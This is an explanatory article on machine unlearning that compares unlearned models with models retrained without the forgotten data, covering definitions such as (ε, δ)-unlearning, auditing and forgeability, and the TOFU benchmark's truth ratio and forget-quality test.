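# Comparing unlearned models with models never trained on the forgotten data

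## What are an unlearned model and a never-trained model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model to remove the effect of some of its training data. To test a method, researchers usually train another model from scratch without that data and check how closely the two models agree. Much of the recent work is on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge collections of web text and can repeat parts of it.

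*TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) gives the simple example of a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A language model trained on a broad scrape of the web may correctly answer factual questions about this person, and she may not want it to. Suppose she asks the developer to remove her from the model. The article is then the *forget set*, the training data whose effect the developer has to remove. The rest of the training data is the *retain set*, whose effect should stay. The *original model* is the one trained on both sets, as it was when she made the request.

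The developer can apply an unlearning procedure to the original model, which produces the *unlearned model*. Or the developer can discard the original model, delete the article and run the whole training again on the retain set alone, which produces the *never-trained model*. Papers also call this the retrained, retain, mirror or oracle model. In the notation of *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full data and $S$ the forget set. The original model is $A(D)$, the never-trained model is $A(D \setminus S)$, and an unlearning method $U$ starts from $A(D)$ and is meant to produce a model close to $A(D \setminus S)$.

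This example is deliberately easy because the data to be forgotten is a single article. Former presidents and pop stars appear in so many documents that it is unclear what forgetting them would mean, as Maini and colleagues point out.

### Where the yardstick came from

People were asking for their personal information to be removed before chatbots existed. In its 2014 "right to be forgotten" ruling, the European Union's top court affirmed people's right to control what appears when someone searches for their names. By July 2015, Google had received more than a quarter of a million removal requests, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation then extended erasure duties to companies that hold personal data.

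Removing data from a trained model is harder than dropping a link from a search engine, because deleting the record leaves the model unchanged. Cao and Yang named this problem in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They cited a model for dosing the drug warfarin from which an attacker with some demographic information about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. They also gave reasons other than privacy. A malware detector needs to forget samples that an attacker planted in its training data, and a recommendation system should be able to forget a search that somebody else made on your laptop.

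Researchers judged unlearned models against never-trained models from the beginning. Cao and Yang measured what they called completeness, the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained system give the same prediction. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, so two systems that make the same mistake count as agreeing.

For the simple systems Cao and Yang studied, an unlearned model could fully agree with a retrained one. A naive Bayes classifier, for instance, needs only counts from its training data, such as how many malicious samples contain a certain feature. To forget a sample, Cao and Yang subtracted it from the counts and recomputed the classifier. The result was identical to a retrained classifier because retraining would have produced the same counts. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took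 over a day.

Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, have no such counts to adjust. Each update during training builds on all the updates before it, so one article affects everything the model learns afterwards. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore defined unlearning as successful if training on a data point and then unlearning it produces the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of the data), so two runs on identical data produce different models.

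Retraining satisfies this standard by definition, since the retrained model is a draw from the distribution that the standard names. Bourtoule and colleagues add that nobody can confirm the removal by inspecting the finished weights, because training on the same data can produce different weights, and training on different data can produce similar ones. The assurance therefore comes from the training procedure. The woman in the Wikipedia article can trust the never-trained model because her article was not in the run that produced it, and Bourtoule and colleagues call this a certificate.

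Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation. The developer would have to repeat the entire training run to remove one article, and then do it again for the next request. Bourtoule and colleagues tried to reduce this computation with SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that a removal request affects only one shard. That shard's model can be retrained from a saved checkpoint instead of from scratch. They measured speed-ups of 4.63 times on a data set of purchases and 2.45 times on images of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder image data set, the speed-up was 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, though starting from an already trained model recovered most of that loss. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the saving disappears if the forget set is spread over all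 the shards.

SISA is still *exact unlearning* because it retrains, if only in part, without the forget set. *Approximate unlearning* instead alters the original model, with the aim of closely matching the never-trained one. It is meant to be faster than retraining, and for a 2023 competition Triantafillou and colleagues cut off any entry that ran for longer than roughly a fifth of the retraining time. Sometimes approximate unlearning is the only option. In *Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) mention federated learning, where the developer may not have access to the training data needed to retrain.

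A developer who had a never-trained model would deploy it instead of using unlearning, so the comparison happens almost entirely in experiments small enough for researchers to train both models. Maini and colleagues, for example, briefly train an existing model on information about 200 invented authors, so producing a never-trained counterpart takes little compute.

### Likelihood and membership inference

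Most unlearning methods and most tests of them use the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. The model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the article contains the sentence "Her father was a florist". After "Her father was a", the original model might give "florist" a probability of 0.9 and the never-trained model 0.001. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the likelihood of the sentence. This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so Maini and colleagues take its $n$-th root for an $n$-token answer, which gives an average probability per token.

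A never-trained model still gives the sentence a likelihood above zero, because grammar alone makes "was" and "a" easy to predict. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, illustrate this with a simplified nine-token answer about an invented author's parents. After they apply their method, PINT, the model no longer predicts "florist", "game" and "developer", but it still correctly predicts the other six tokens, which reveal little about the parents.

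*Membership inference* means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest attack checks whether the model gives the text a suspiciously high likelihood compared with similar texts. Anyone who has the article and can see the model's probabilities could use this to check on the developer. In *under-unlearning*, the unlearned model still gives the article a higher likelihood than a never-trained model does. In *over-unlearning*, it gives the article a lower likelihood than it would give a text it has never seen. This can also reveal that the article was in the training data, because ordinary unseen text does not get such extremely low probabilities.

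### Four unlearning methods

**Gradient ascent** adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the likelihood of the forget set, the reverse of normal training, which raises the likelihood of the training text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the intuition as "reverting" the original optimization. But the likelihood can always fall further, and the steps do not get smaller once the text is forgotten. The model may approach the never-trained model at first, but it then moves past it and eventually produces gibberish on every subject, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. A common variant, gradient difference, trains on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage.

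**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is their remedy. It also lowers the likelihood of the forget set, but it keeps track of how far the likelihood has already fallen. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. The resulting steps are those of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight of $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the weight. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer has become ten times less probable the weight is down to about 0.18, and it keeps shrinking. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO turns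 back into gradient ascent.

**Training on "I don't know" answers** replaces the forgotten answer with a refusal. Maini and colleagues pair each question in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer" and train on these pairs and retain data. The output stays readable. Shkabrii and colleagues object that the method teaches the model a new behaviour, which a model that had never seen the article would have no particular reason to show.

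**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes a network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next as the network processes text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method picks a layer and a random vector, then trains the model so that the layer's activations on forget data move towards that vector, while its activations on retain data stay close to those of the original model. If this succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same input for every part of the forgotten text. Shkabrii and colleagues explain that, in the example of the author's parents, the model would then have to give the father and the mother the same occupation, or give no answer.

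None of these methods uses a never-trained model while it runs. Each uses a substitute target (a lower likelihood, a refusal, or a random vector), so any resemblance between the unlearned model and a never-trained one is a by-product.

### Three comparisons

People who say that unlearning "worked" may have any of three comparisons in mind. Comparing the unlearned model with the original model shows how much it has lost. Comparing it with the never-trained model shows whether it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. The third comparison is with a target set in advance, such as zero correct answers.

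The woman in the Wikipedia article shows how these differ. Suppose the developer writes 20 questions about her (the numbers here are invented). The original model answers 19 correctly. The never-trained model answers 4 correctly, because her name suggests a country and a first language, and a couple of other answers are easy to guess. Three unlearning runs might score as follows.

| Behaviour after unlearning | Correct answers | Compared with the original model (19) | Compared with the never-trained model (4) | Compared with a target of zero |
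|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still recalls half of the article | 10 | Large drop | Under-unlearning | Fails |
| Refuses every question | 0 | Large drop | No match | Passes |
| Gives plausible guesses, mostly wrong | 4 | Large drop | Same score | Fails |

The comparison with the original model is the least informative here because every run passes it. The other two comparisons conflict on both the model that refuses and the model that guesses. Even the matching score of 4 is weak evidence, because the two models could answer different questions correctly or assign very different likelihoods to the article.

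Never-trained models guess when asked about facts missing from their training data. Shkabrii and colleagues asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the invented authors in TOFU. The original model gave the answer from its training data, a florist and a game developer. The never-trained model made the father a respected doctor and the mother a distinguished military officer. The model unlearned with PINT gave an actor and a professor of literature. This is a good result if the goal is to match the never-trained model. Whether that is the right goal is a separate question, and a real person might not be happy with a chatbot that makes up parents for her.

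A fixed target suits Li and colleagues, who want a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon. For that purpose, it matters less what the model would have answered had it never read the relevant texts. Their benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, so the sensible target is 25%, the score of random guessing. A model that scored zero would need some trace of the right answers to avoid them every time. Shkabrii and colleagues used the 25% target for a model with 70 billion parameters and reduced its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%. A model of the same size that never trained on the material might score higher than 25%, since general knowledge of computing could help it with some of the questions.

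The choice of reference also matters when judging whether an unlearned model has kept what it should. Shkabrii and colleagues measure the model's usefulness relative to the original, while Triantafillou and colleagues divide its accuracy by that of the never-trained model. For a single Wikipedia article, the two references will hardly differ. But Bourtoule and colleagues note that retraining without a large forget set can lower accuracy. An unlearned model may then look damaged compared with the original even though it does no worse than the never-trained model.

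## When do two models count as indistinguishable?

Because training involves chance, even a perfectly unlearned model will differ from any particular model that was never trained on the forgotten data. Researchers therefore have to compare the distribution of models that unlearning could produce with the distribution that retraining without that data could produce.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models from 100 retraining runs correctly answer between 1 and 7 of the 20 questions about the woman in the Wikipedia article, with an average of 4. A single unlearned model that gets 4 right looks normal. But if 100 unlearning runs all give models that get exactly 4 right, anyone who sees the whole batch can tell that the models were unlearned rather than retrained.

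### The (ε, δ) definition

The usual measure of closeness comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Let $M_u$ be a randomly drawn unlearned model and $M_n$ a randomly drawn never-trained model. Triantafillou and colleagues call a method $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

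$$\Pr[M_u \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_n \in R] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[M_n \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_u \in R] + \delta.$$

The set $R$ can be read as the models that a test flags. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how much more often the test may flag one kind of model than the other. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the two rates must be equal, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ one may be 2.7 times the other. The number $\delta$ is an allowance for rare failures. It needs to be very small, because a method that returned the untouched original model 1 time in 100, and a properly retrained model the other 99 times, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

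Now take a test that flags 90% of unlearned models and 30% of never-trained ones, with $\delta = 0$. The first inequality gives $0.9 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.3$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The models that the test leaves alone also carry information. They make up 70% of the never-trained models but only 10% of the unlearned ones, so $0.7 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.1$ and $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 7 = 1.95$. Both inequalities have to hold, so the larger bound counts. In general, if the test misses a share $a$ of the unlearned models and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the never-trained ones,

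$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the same test would give a bound of 1.87.

If someone receives a single model that is equally likely to be an unlearned model or one never trained on the forgotten data, and $\delta = 0$, no test can identify which it is correctly more than $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. This limit is 52.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and over 99% at $\varepsilon = 5$.

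Any one test gives only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, because a better test might separate the models more. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every possible test. Methods that come with such a proof are called *certified unlearning*. They typically add random noise to the weights, and most of the proofs assume a simpler training problem than training a neural network.

The (ε, δ) definition is popular, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that other measures of distance between distributions would also work, as long as they still compare unlearning with retraining.

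### Weights, activations and outputs

Researchers can compare the two kinds of model by their weights, internal activations or outputs. A match in weights is the strongest because (ε, δ)-indistinguishability holds after any further processing, as Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Unseen Threat*. If the weights match for some $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, anything computed from them matches at least as well, including the activations and outputs on any given text. A match in activations through the last layer also carries over to the outputs.

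Two models can produce the same outputs without having the same weights or internal computations. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same. This is one reason the raw distance between two sets of weights means little. Two models can also give the same answers when one of them still computes facts from the forgotten article in a middle layer but its later layers don't use them.

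In practice, most comparisons use what Hsu and colleagues call a readout function, which reduces a model to a number such as its accuracy on the forget set, the result of a membership inference attack, or the time it takes to relearn the forget set. This takes much less work than comparing millions of weights, but two models that match on one readout may still differ on any of the others.

An unlearned model that matches a retrained one on the forget set may still differ from it on slightly altered versions of the same inputs. Hsu and colleagues slightly altered forget-set images and looked for cases where the unlearned model still classified the image correctly but a retrained model did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they found this "residual knowledge" for over 7% of the forget set. Two retrained models would also disagree about some altered images,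 so the 7% is worrying only insofar as it exceeds that ordinary disagreement.

### Estimating ε from hundreds of models

The 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is the best-known attempt to measure $\varepsilon$ directly. It drew 1,121 teams. In its scenario, a model was trained to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then asked for their data to be removed. Their data, the forget set, made up about 2% of the training data. The organizers ran each team's method 512 times and compared the resulting models with 512 retrained models. All the models were ResNet-18s, a small type of image network.

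They compared the models' outputs by recording, for each image in the forget set, how confident each of the 1,024 models was in the correct age group. This gave one histogram for the unlearned models and one for the retrained models. They then tried many simple rules for separating the two histograms, such as "call it unlearned if the confidence is above this threshold", and used the formula above to turn each rule's error rates into a bound on $\varepsilon$. They used the bound from the most successful rule as the image's $\varepsilon$. Every extra 0.5 of $\varepsilon$ halved the image's points, and the average over all images was the method's score for forgetting.

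The number of models limits what this procedure can detect. With 512 of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the estimate can't go above about 6.2 unless a rule separates the two groups perfectly.

Triantafillou and colleagues later reran the leading entries more carefully and found that several beat existing published methods. Most entries worked in two phases, first damaging the model (by resetting some layers or adding noise, for example) and then repairing it by training on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights and also lost the most accuracy. Some of the lead over older methods may be due to the contest teams having spent weeks improving their scores on this measure.

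Some images had a high $\varepsilon$ under all 12 methods tested, so a good average can hide individuals whose data remain easy to detect. The most common measure in the literature, the gap in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, was a poor guide to the forgetting score, because methods with similar gaps had very different scores.

The drawback of this procedure is the amount of computation it requires. The most thorough version makes 20 separate estimates, each from 1,024 fresh models of each kind, which takes more than 20,000 retraining runs and as many runs of the original training. The organizers found that versions that reuse models, and so need fewer runs, mostly rank the methods in the same order. But even 512 retraining runs are infeasible for a large language model. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that running such an evaluation for every deletion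 request would defeat the purpose of unlearning. A developer could evaluate a method once and then rely on it, but only with good evidence that it works equally well on new forget sets. Benchmarks for language models usually use just one never-trained model and many questions, as TOFU does for its forget quality score.

### Auditing with fewer runs

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) need far fewer training runs in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. In their main experiment, they set aside 4,500 images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In each run, they trained a model on the retain set plus a random half of these images, then had it unlearn that half. The model never trained on the other half. An auditor who saw only the final model's outputs then guessed which half each image belonged to, and could skip the hardest 1,500. If the unlearning were perfect, the auditor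 would do no better than chance, or about 1,500 correct out of 3,000. The auditor had 50 practice runs to learn what the outputs look like for unlearned images, and was then scored on 10 more.

This design does not use never-trained models. If unlearning works, two unlearned models that started from different halves are each within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the same never-trained distribution, so they are within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other. The audit measures how far apart the unlearned models are and halves the result.

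The bounds can also go much higher than in the competition, because the auditor guesses thousands of images at once and is very unlikely to get most of them right by luck. On CIFAR-100, the bound was about 80 both for gradient ascent and for continuing to train on the retain set. At that level, the definition offers no protection. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method that uses second derivatives of the loss to estimate how the weights should move. That method had a certificate, but the proof assumed a convex loss (one with a single valley), which neural networks don't have.

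On a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the bounds were lower, from 0.17 for gradient ascent to 16 for continued training on the retain set. The 0.17 is hard to interpret. Sarmasarkar and colleagues got a bound near zero for one certified method even with its guaranteed $\varepsilon$ set to 100,000, which guarantees almost nothing. On a one-dimensional toy problem, a guarantee of 10 produced bounds of only 1.2 and 2.5, depending on the test. So a high bound is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a low one may just mean that the auditor wasn't good enough. The audit is also limited to $\delta = 0$, so a method whose guarantee allows for rare failures could exceed the bound without violating that guarantee.

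### Computational unlearning

The attackers so far have seen only the finished models. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, also give the attacker the original model. They define unlearning through a game between a challenger and an adversary, in the way that cryptographers define secure encryption:

1. The challenger tells the adversary which training and unlearning algorithms it uses.
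2. The adversary chooses the training data.
3. The challenger trains the original model and hands it over.
4. The adversary chooses the forget set.
5. The challenger produces an unlearned model from the original, and trains a never-trained model on the remaining data.
6. The challenger flips a coin to decide the order and presents the two models. In the white-box version the adversary gets their weights, and in the black-box version it can only query them.
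7. The adversary says which model is which.

A method achieves *computational unlearning* if no adversary with realistic computing power can win with a probability noticeably above one half. Specifically, the adversary's advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial as a security parameter grows. A simple system such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and looks up the most similar ones, can meet this standard by deleting the examples to be forgotten.

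Brimhall and colleagues played the game with ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and four published unlearning methods, one of them certified. Their adversary used one score from a membership inference attack and another that measured how far a candidate model's predictions on slightly noisy forget-set images diverged from those of the original model. The adversary always won more than 60% of the 128 trials at each forget-set size, and it won more often as the forget set grew. It won every trial when the forget set was an entire class of 5,000 images. It also won every trial against the certified method with 1,000 random images to forget, at all five noise levels tested.

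The adversary could recognize the unlearned models by two traits. Many were over-unlearned, because their designers had tried to push the membership inference score as low as possible. They were also generally much closer to the original model than a never-trained model would be, which the adversary could detect because it had the original. The certificate doesn't prevent this closeness, because it limits only how far the unlearned models may be from the never-trained ones, and they can all be on the side nearest the original.

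It is debatable how much this matters to the woman in the Wikipedia article. Someone trying to find out whether she had been in the training data would need a copy of the model from before her request. Many people would have one if anyone could download the model, but few would if the developer kept it on its own servers. Brimhall and colleagues accept that a sufficiently tight certificate may be enough in the second case.

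They also prove two results about which methods can achieve computational unlearning. The first is that if training is random, as it is for neural networks, no deterministic method can, meaning no method that always turns the same original model into the same unlearned model. The adversary can run the method on the original model and pick the candidate that is identical to the result. Three of the four methods in the experiment are deterministic, and this alone makes them fail. The proof would not apply to a method that added a tiny amount of noise, but the adversary could then pick the candidate closest to its own result. If training is deterministic, the adversary can instead repeat the retraining, so unlearning has to reproduce the retrained model exactly.

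This also explains how a method can have a small $\varepsilon$ and still lose. In the definition given earlier, the unlearned model is random partly because the original training was random, but that randomness is gone once the adversary holds the original model.

The other result concerns differential privacy. Suppose the developer adds noise to every answer so that no one can detect the effect of any training data, and responds to deletion requests by changing only the noise. This can satisfy the black-box version of the game, but only with so much noise that the model becomes useless. The model stays the same after every request, including a request to forget the whole training set, so it has to be indistinguishable from a model with random weights. Brimhall and colleagues stress that the proof covers only noise added to the answers. Noise added during training might still achieve computational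 unlearning with a useful model.

### Forgeability

Suppose the woman asks for proof that the developer removed her article. Bourtoule and colleagues had already warned that the weights can't provide it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a developer could also fake the training log. The paper uses the term *forgeability* to mean that one data set can replace another and lead to the same weights.

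At each step of training a neural network, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, works out how each would change the weights, and applies the average of those changes. A different batch can have almost the same average. A developer who has kept a training log can therefore replace every batch that contained the article with one that didn't but would have led to nearly the same step. The log now describes a training run without the article, and it ends at the weights that the developer already had. Under a definition based only on weights, the article counts as unlearned even though the developer hasn't changed the model.

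Large batches make this easier. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the change from a single example, the average over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$, so the averages of any two large batches from the same source are close. Thudi and colleagues prove that a developer who can choose the batch size and keep drawing new data can forge almost any data set to within any error above zero, even with a replacement that shares no examples with it. In a test on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they reproduced a training step with an error of about $10^{-6}$ by picking the best of many random batches of 1,000.

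Whether that is good enough depends on who checks the log. Repeating a training step honestly also gives slightly different weights, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this ordinary error at about $10^{-8}$ for the same type of digit network. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forged steps were off by at least 10,000 times the ordinary error at standard precision. Replacing one example in a large batch was sometimes much less noticeable, especially if the model had already learned that example well and it barely affected the step. But the article would have come up many times during training, and the forger would have to avoid detection every time.

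A checker who knows the ordinary error can catch the existing attacks, but it is hard to decide how much error to allow. An honest log made on one type of chip can show an error of $10^{-6}$ when checked on another, and a checker who allowed only $10^{-8}$ would reject it. Suliman and colleagues leave open whether someone will find a better attack.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can only be defined for a procedure, not for a set of weights. The (ε, δ) definition fits this view, since $\varepsilon$ describes a method rather than a single model. But a certificate for a method is of little use to the woman unless she can check that the developer ran that method. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers one way to check this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two of the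 known forging attacks.

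## How do TOFU and MUSE compare an unlearned model with a never-trained one?

TOFU and MUSE, two widely used benchmarks for language models, compare the unlearned model with a single never-trained one. To save computation, both *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it briefly on new material. The original model is fine-tuned on all of the new material, while the never-trained one starts from the same existing model and is fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

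### TOFU's invented authors

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write them. When they first tried a generic prompt, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980, often in August, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". Another language model might guess such details without having seen them. For the final version, the researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

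TOFU then fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) and the smaller Phi-1.5. To check that the models had learned the material, it used ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 0.36 to 0.98.

The three forget sets contain 2, 10 and 20 authors (1%, 5% and 10% of the total), with 40, 200 and 400 questions respectively. Each forget set has its own never-trained model, fine-tuned on the remaining 99%, 95% or 90% of the authors.

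### The truth ratio

One of the questions asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the correct answer is historical fiction. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording in the training data, and a model could lose that wording but still express the fact in other words. Measuring the probability of the training answer is therefore the simplest test, but not a sufficient one, so GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase of each correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form, such as one that gives Montenegro's genre as romance.

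Let $q$ be the question, $\tilde a$ the correct paraphrase, $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ the wrong answers and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The *truth ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The denominator is the correct answer's average probability per token, and the numerator is the same quantity averaged over the five wrong answers. With invented numbers, three models might compare as follows on the Montenegro question.

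| Model | Correct answer | Five wrong answers | Average of the wrong answers | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Never-trained | 0.40 | 0.42, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Over-unlearned | 0.05 | 0.14, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

A low ratio means that the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The over-unlearned model gives the correct answer a lower probability than a lack of training on the data would explain. The never-trained model's ratio is close to 1 but not exactly 1, because some wrong answers sound more plausible than others. TOFU therefore compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of an actual never-trained model instead of checking whether they equal 1.

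The ratio also varies less with the random seed than plain probabilities do. Maini and colleagues point out that two never-trained models that differ only in their seed can give the same answer different probabilities. Dividing by the probability of the correct answer removes some of that difference, because the right and wrong answers share most of their words.

### Forget quality

Each model now has a list of truth ratios, one for every question in the forget set. TOFU compares the two lists with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any value $x$, let $F_u(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at or below $x$, and $F_n(x)$ the same share for the never-trained model. The test looks for the value at which these shares differ most:

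$$D = \max_x |F_u(x) - F_n(x)|.$$

If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8 but 50% of the never-trained model's are, the gap at 0.8 is 0.2, so $D$ is at least 0.2.

The test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists were random samples from the same distribution. This p-value is TOFU's *forget quality*. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference between the two models, and an unlearning method passes if its forget quality is above 0.05.

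Maini and colleagues tried the test on pairs of models whose training they knew. Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, both fine-tuned on the same 90% of the data, scored 0.90 against each other on that data. Pairs of never-trained models with different retain sets scored between 0.77 and 0.99 on questions that neither model had seen. But a model trained with the 10% forget set and one trained without it scored about $10^{-19}$ on that set.

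Before any fine-tuning on TOFU, the starting model clearly failed the comparison with the never-trained model on the 10% forget set, scoring only 0.003 even though it had never seen any of the authors. This is likely because the never-trained model had learned from the other 180 authors what TOFU's answers tend to look like. So forget quality measures similarity to one specific reference, and a model can fail even if it was never trained on the forget set.

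### Why a high p-value is not proof of a match

A high p-value may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference. With $n$ truth ratios from one model and $m$ from the other, the test rejects at significance level $\alpha$ if

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

At the 5% level, the first square root is 1.36. For the 1% forget set, $n$ and $m$ are both 40, so the second square root is 0.22 and the test rejects only when the gap exceeds 0.30. For the 10% forget set, with 400 ratios from each model, it rejects when the gap exceeds 0.10.

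| Forget set | Questions | Largest gap that passes | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Forget quality of the original Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | $7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-19}$ |

An unlearned model with a gap of 0.2 would pass easily on the 1% forget set and fail badly on the 10% one. The last column shows the same effect for a model that has forgotten nothing. With Llama 3.2 3B, a newer and smaller model, the original model scores 0.014 on the 1% forget set, which isn't far from a pass. Scores on different forget sets therefore can't be compared, and a pass at 1% is weak evidence of a match.

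The test also assumes that the two lists are independent samples, but they aren't, because both models answer the same questions. If the lists were independent and came from the same distribution, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The p-values for the never-trained pairs were well above 0.5, presumably because an odd question is odd for both models. This makes the test more lenient than its stated 5% level.

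Finally, the test doesn't account for which question each ratio came from. Suppose the never-trained model has a ratio of 0.3 on question A, where the correct answer is easy to guess, and 0.9 on question B. An unlearned model with 0.9 on A and 0.3 on B gives the test the same two numbers, even though it may have kept the fact needed to answer B.

### TOFU's first results and the gibberish problem

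Maini and colleagues tested four simple methods in 2024, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and training on "I don't know" answers. On the 1% forget set, no method got Llama-2-7B above 0.01, even though the test was lenient. One reason may be that five passes over 40 questions, in batches of 32, update the weights only about ten times. But doubling the number of passes did not get Phi-1.5 over the threshold either.

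On the larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality, but by then they were useless. Some produced gibberish after only two passes. When asked about an invented author's next career steps, one unlearned Llama model began a sentence and then repeated the word "running".

A model that produces gibberish can pass the forget quality test because it gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities. Its truth ratios are then close to 1, much like those of a model that doesn't know the answers. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore report forget quality together with a second score, *model utility*. This is the harmonic mean of nine measurements: the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE and a version of the truth ratio, each on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single bad result pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight of the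 nine measurements are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is only 0.30.

Model utility doesn't include the forget set, so a model can still produce gibberish there without lowering its utility score. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Its method trains the model to treat every next token as equally likely on the forget set, while training on the retain set as usual. After one pass over the 10% forget set, the model still gave the correct occupations of an invented author's parents, and its forget quality was about $10^{-13}$. After the second pass, it answered with a jumble of letters and passed with a forget quality of 0.29. After the third, the answer was just as garbled, but forget quality fell back to about $10^{-14}$. Yuan and colleagues explain that the probabilities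 of the answers kept falling and only briefly matched those of the never-trained model.

They also found readable answers that seemed to leak the forgotten facts despite a high score. They applied NPO, together with training on the retain set, to the 1% forget set. Forget quality peaked at 0.92 after nine passes. At that point, the model's output still implied the correct answer for 11 of the 40 questions (27.5%), according to a program that checks whether one sentence implies another.

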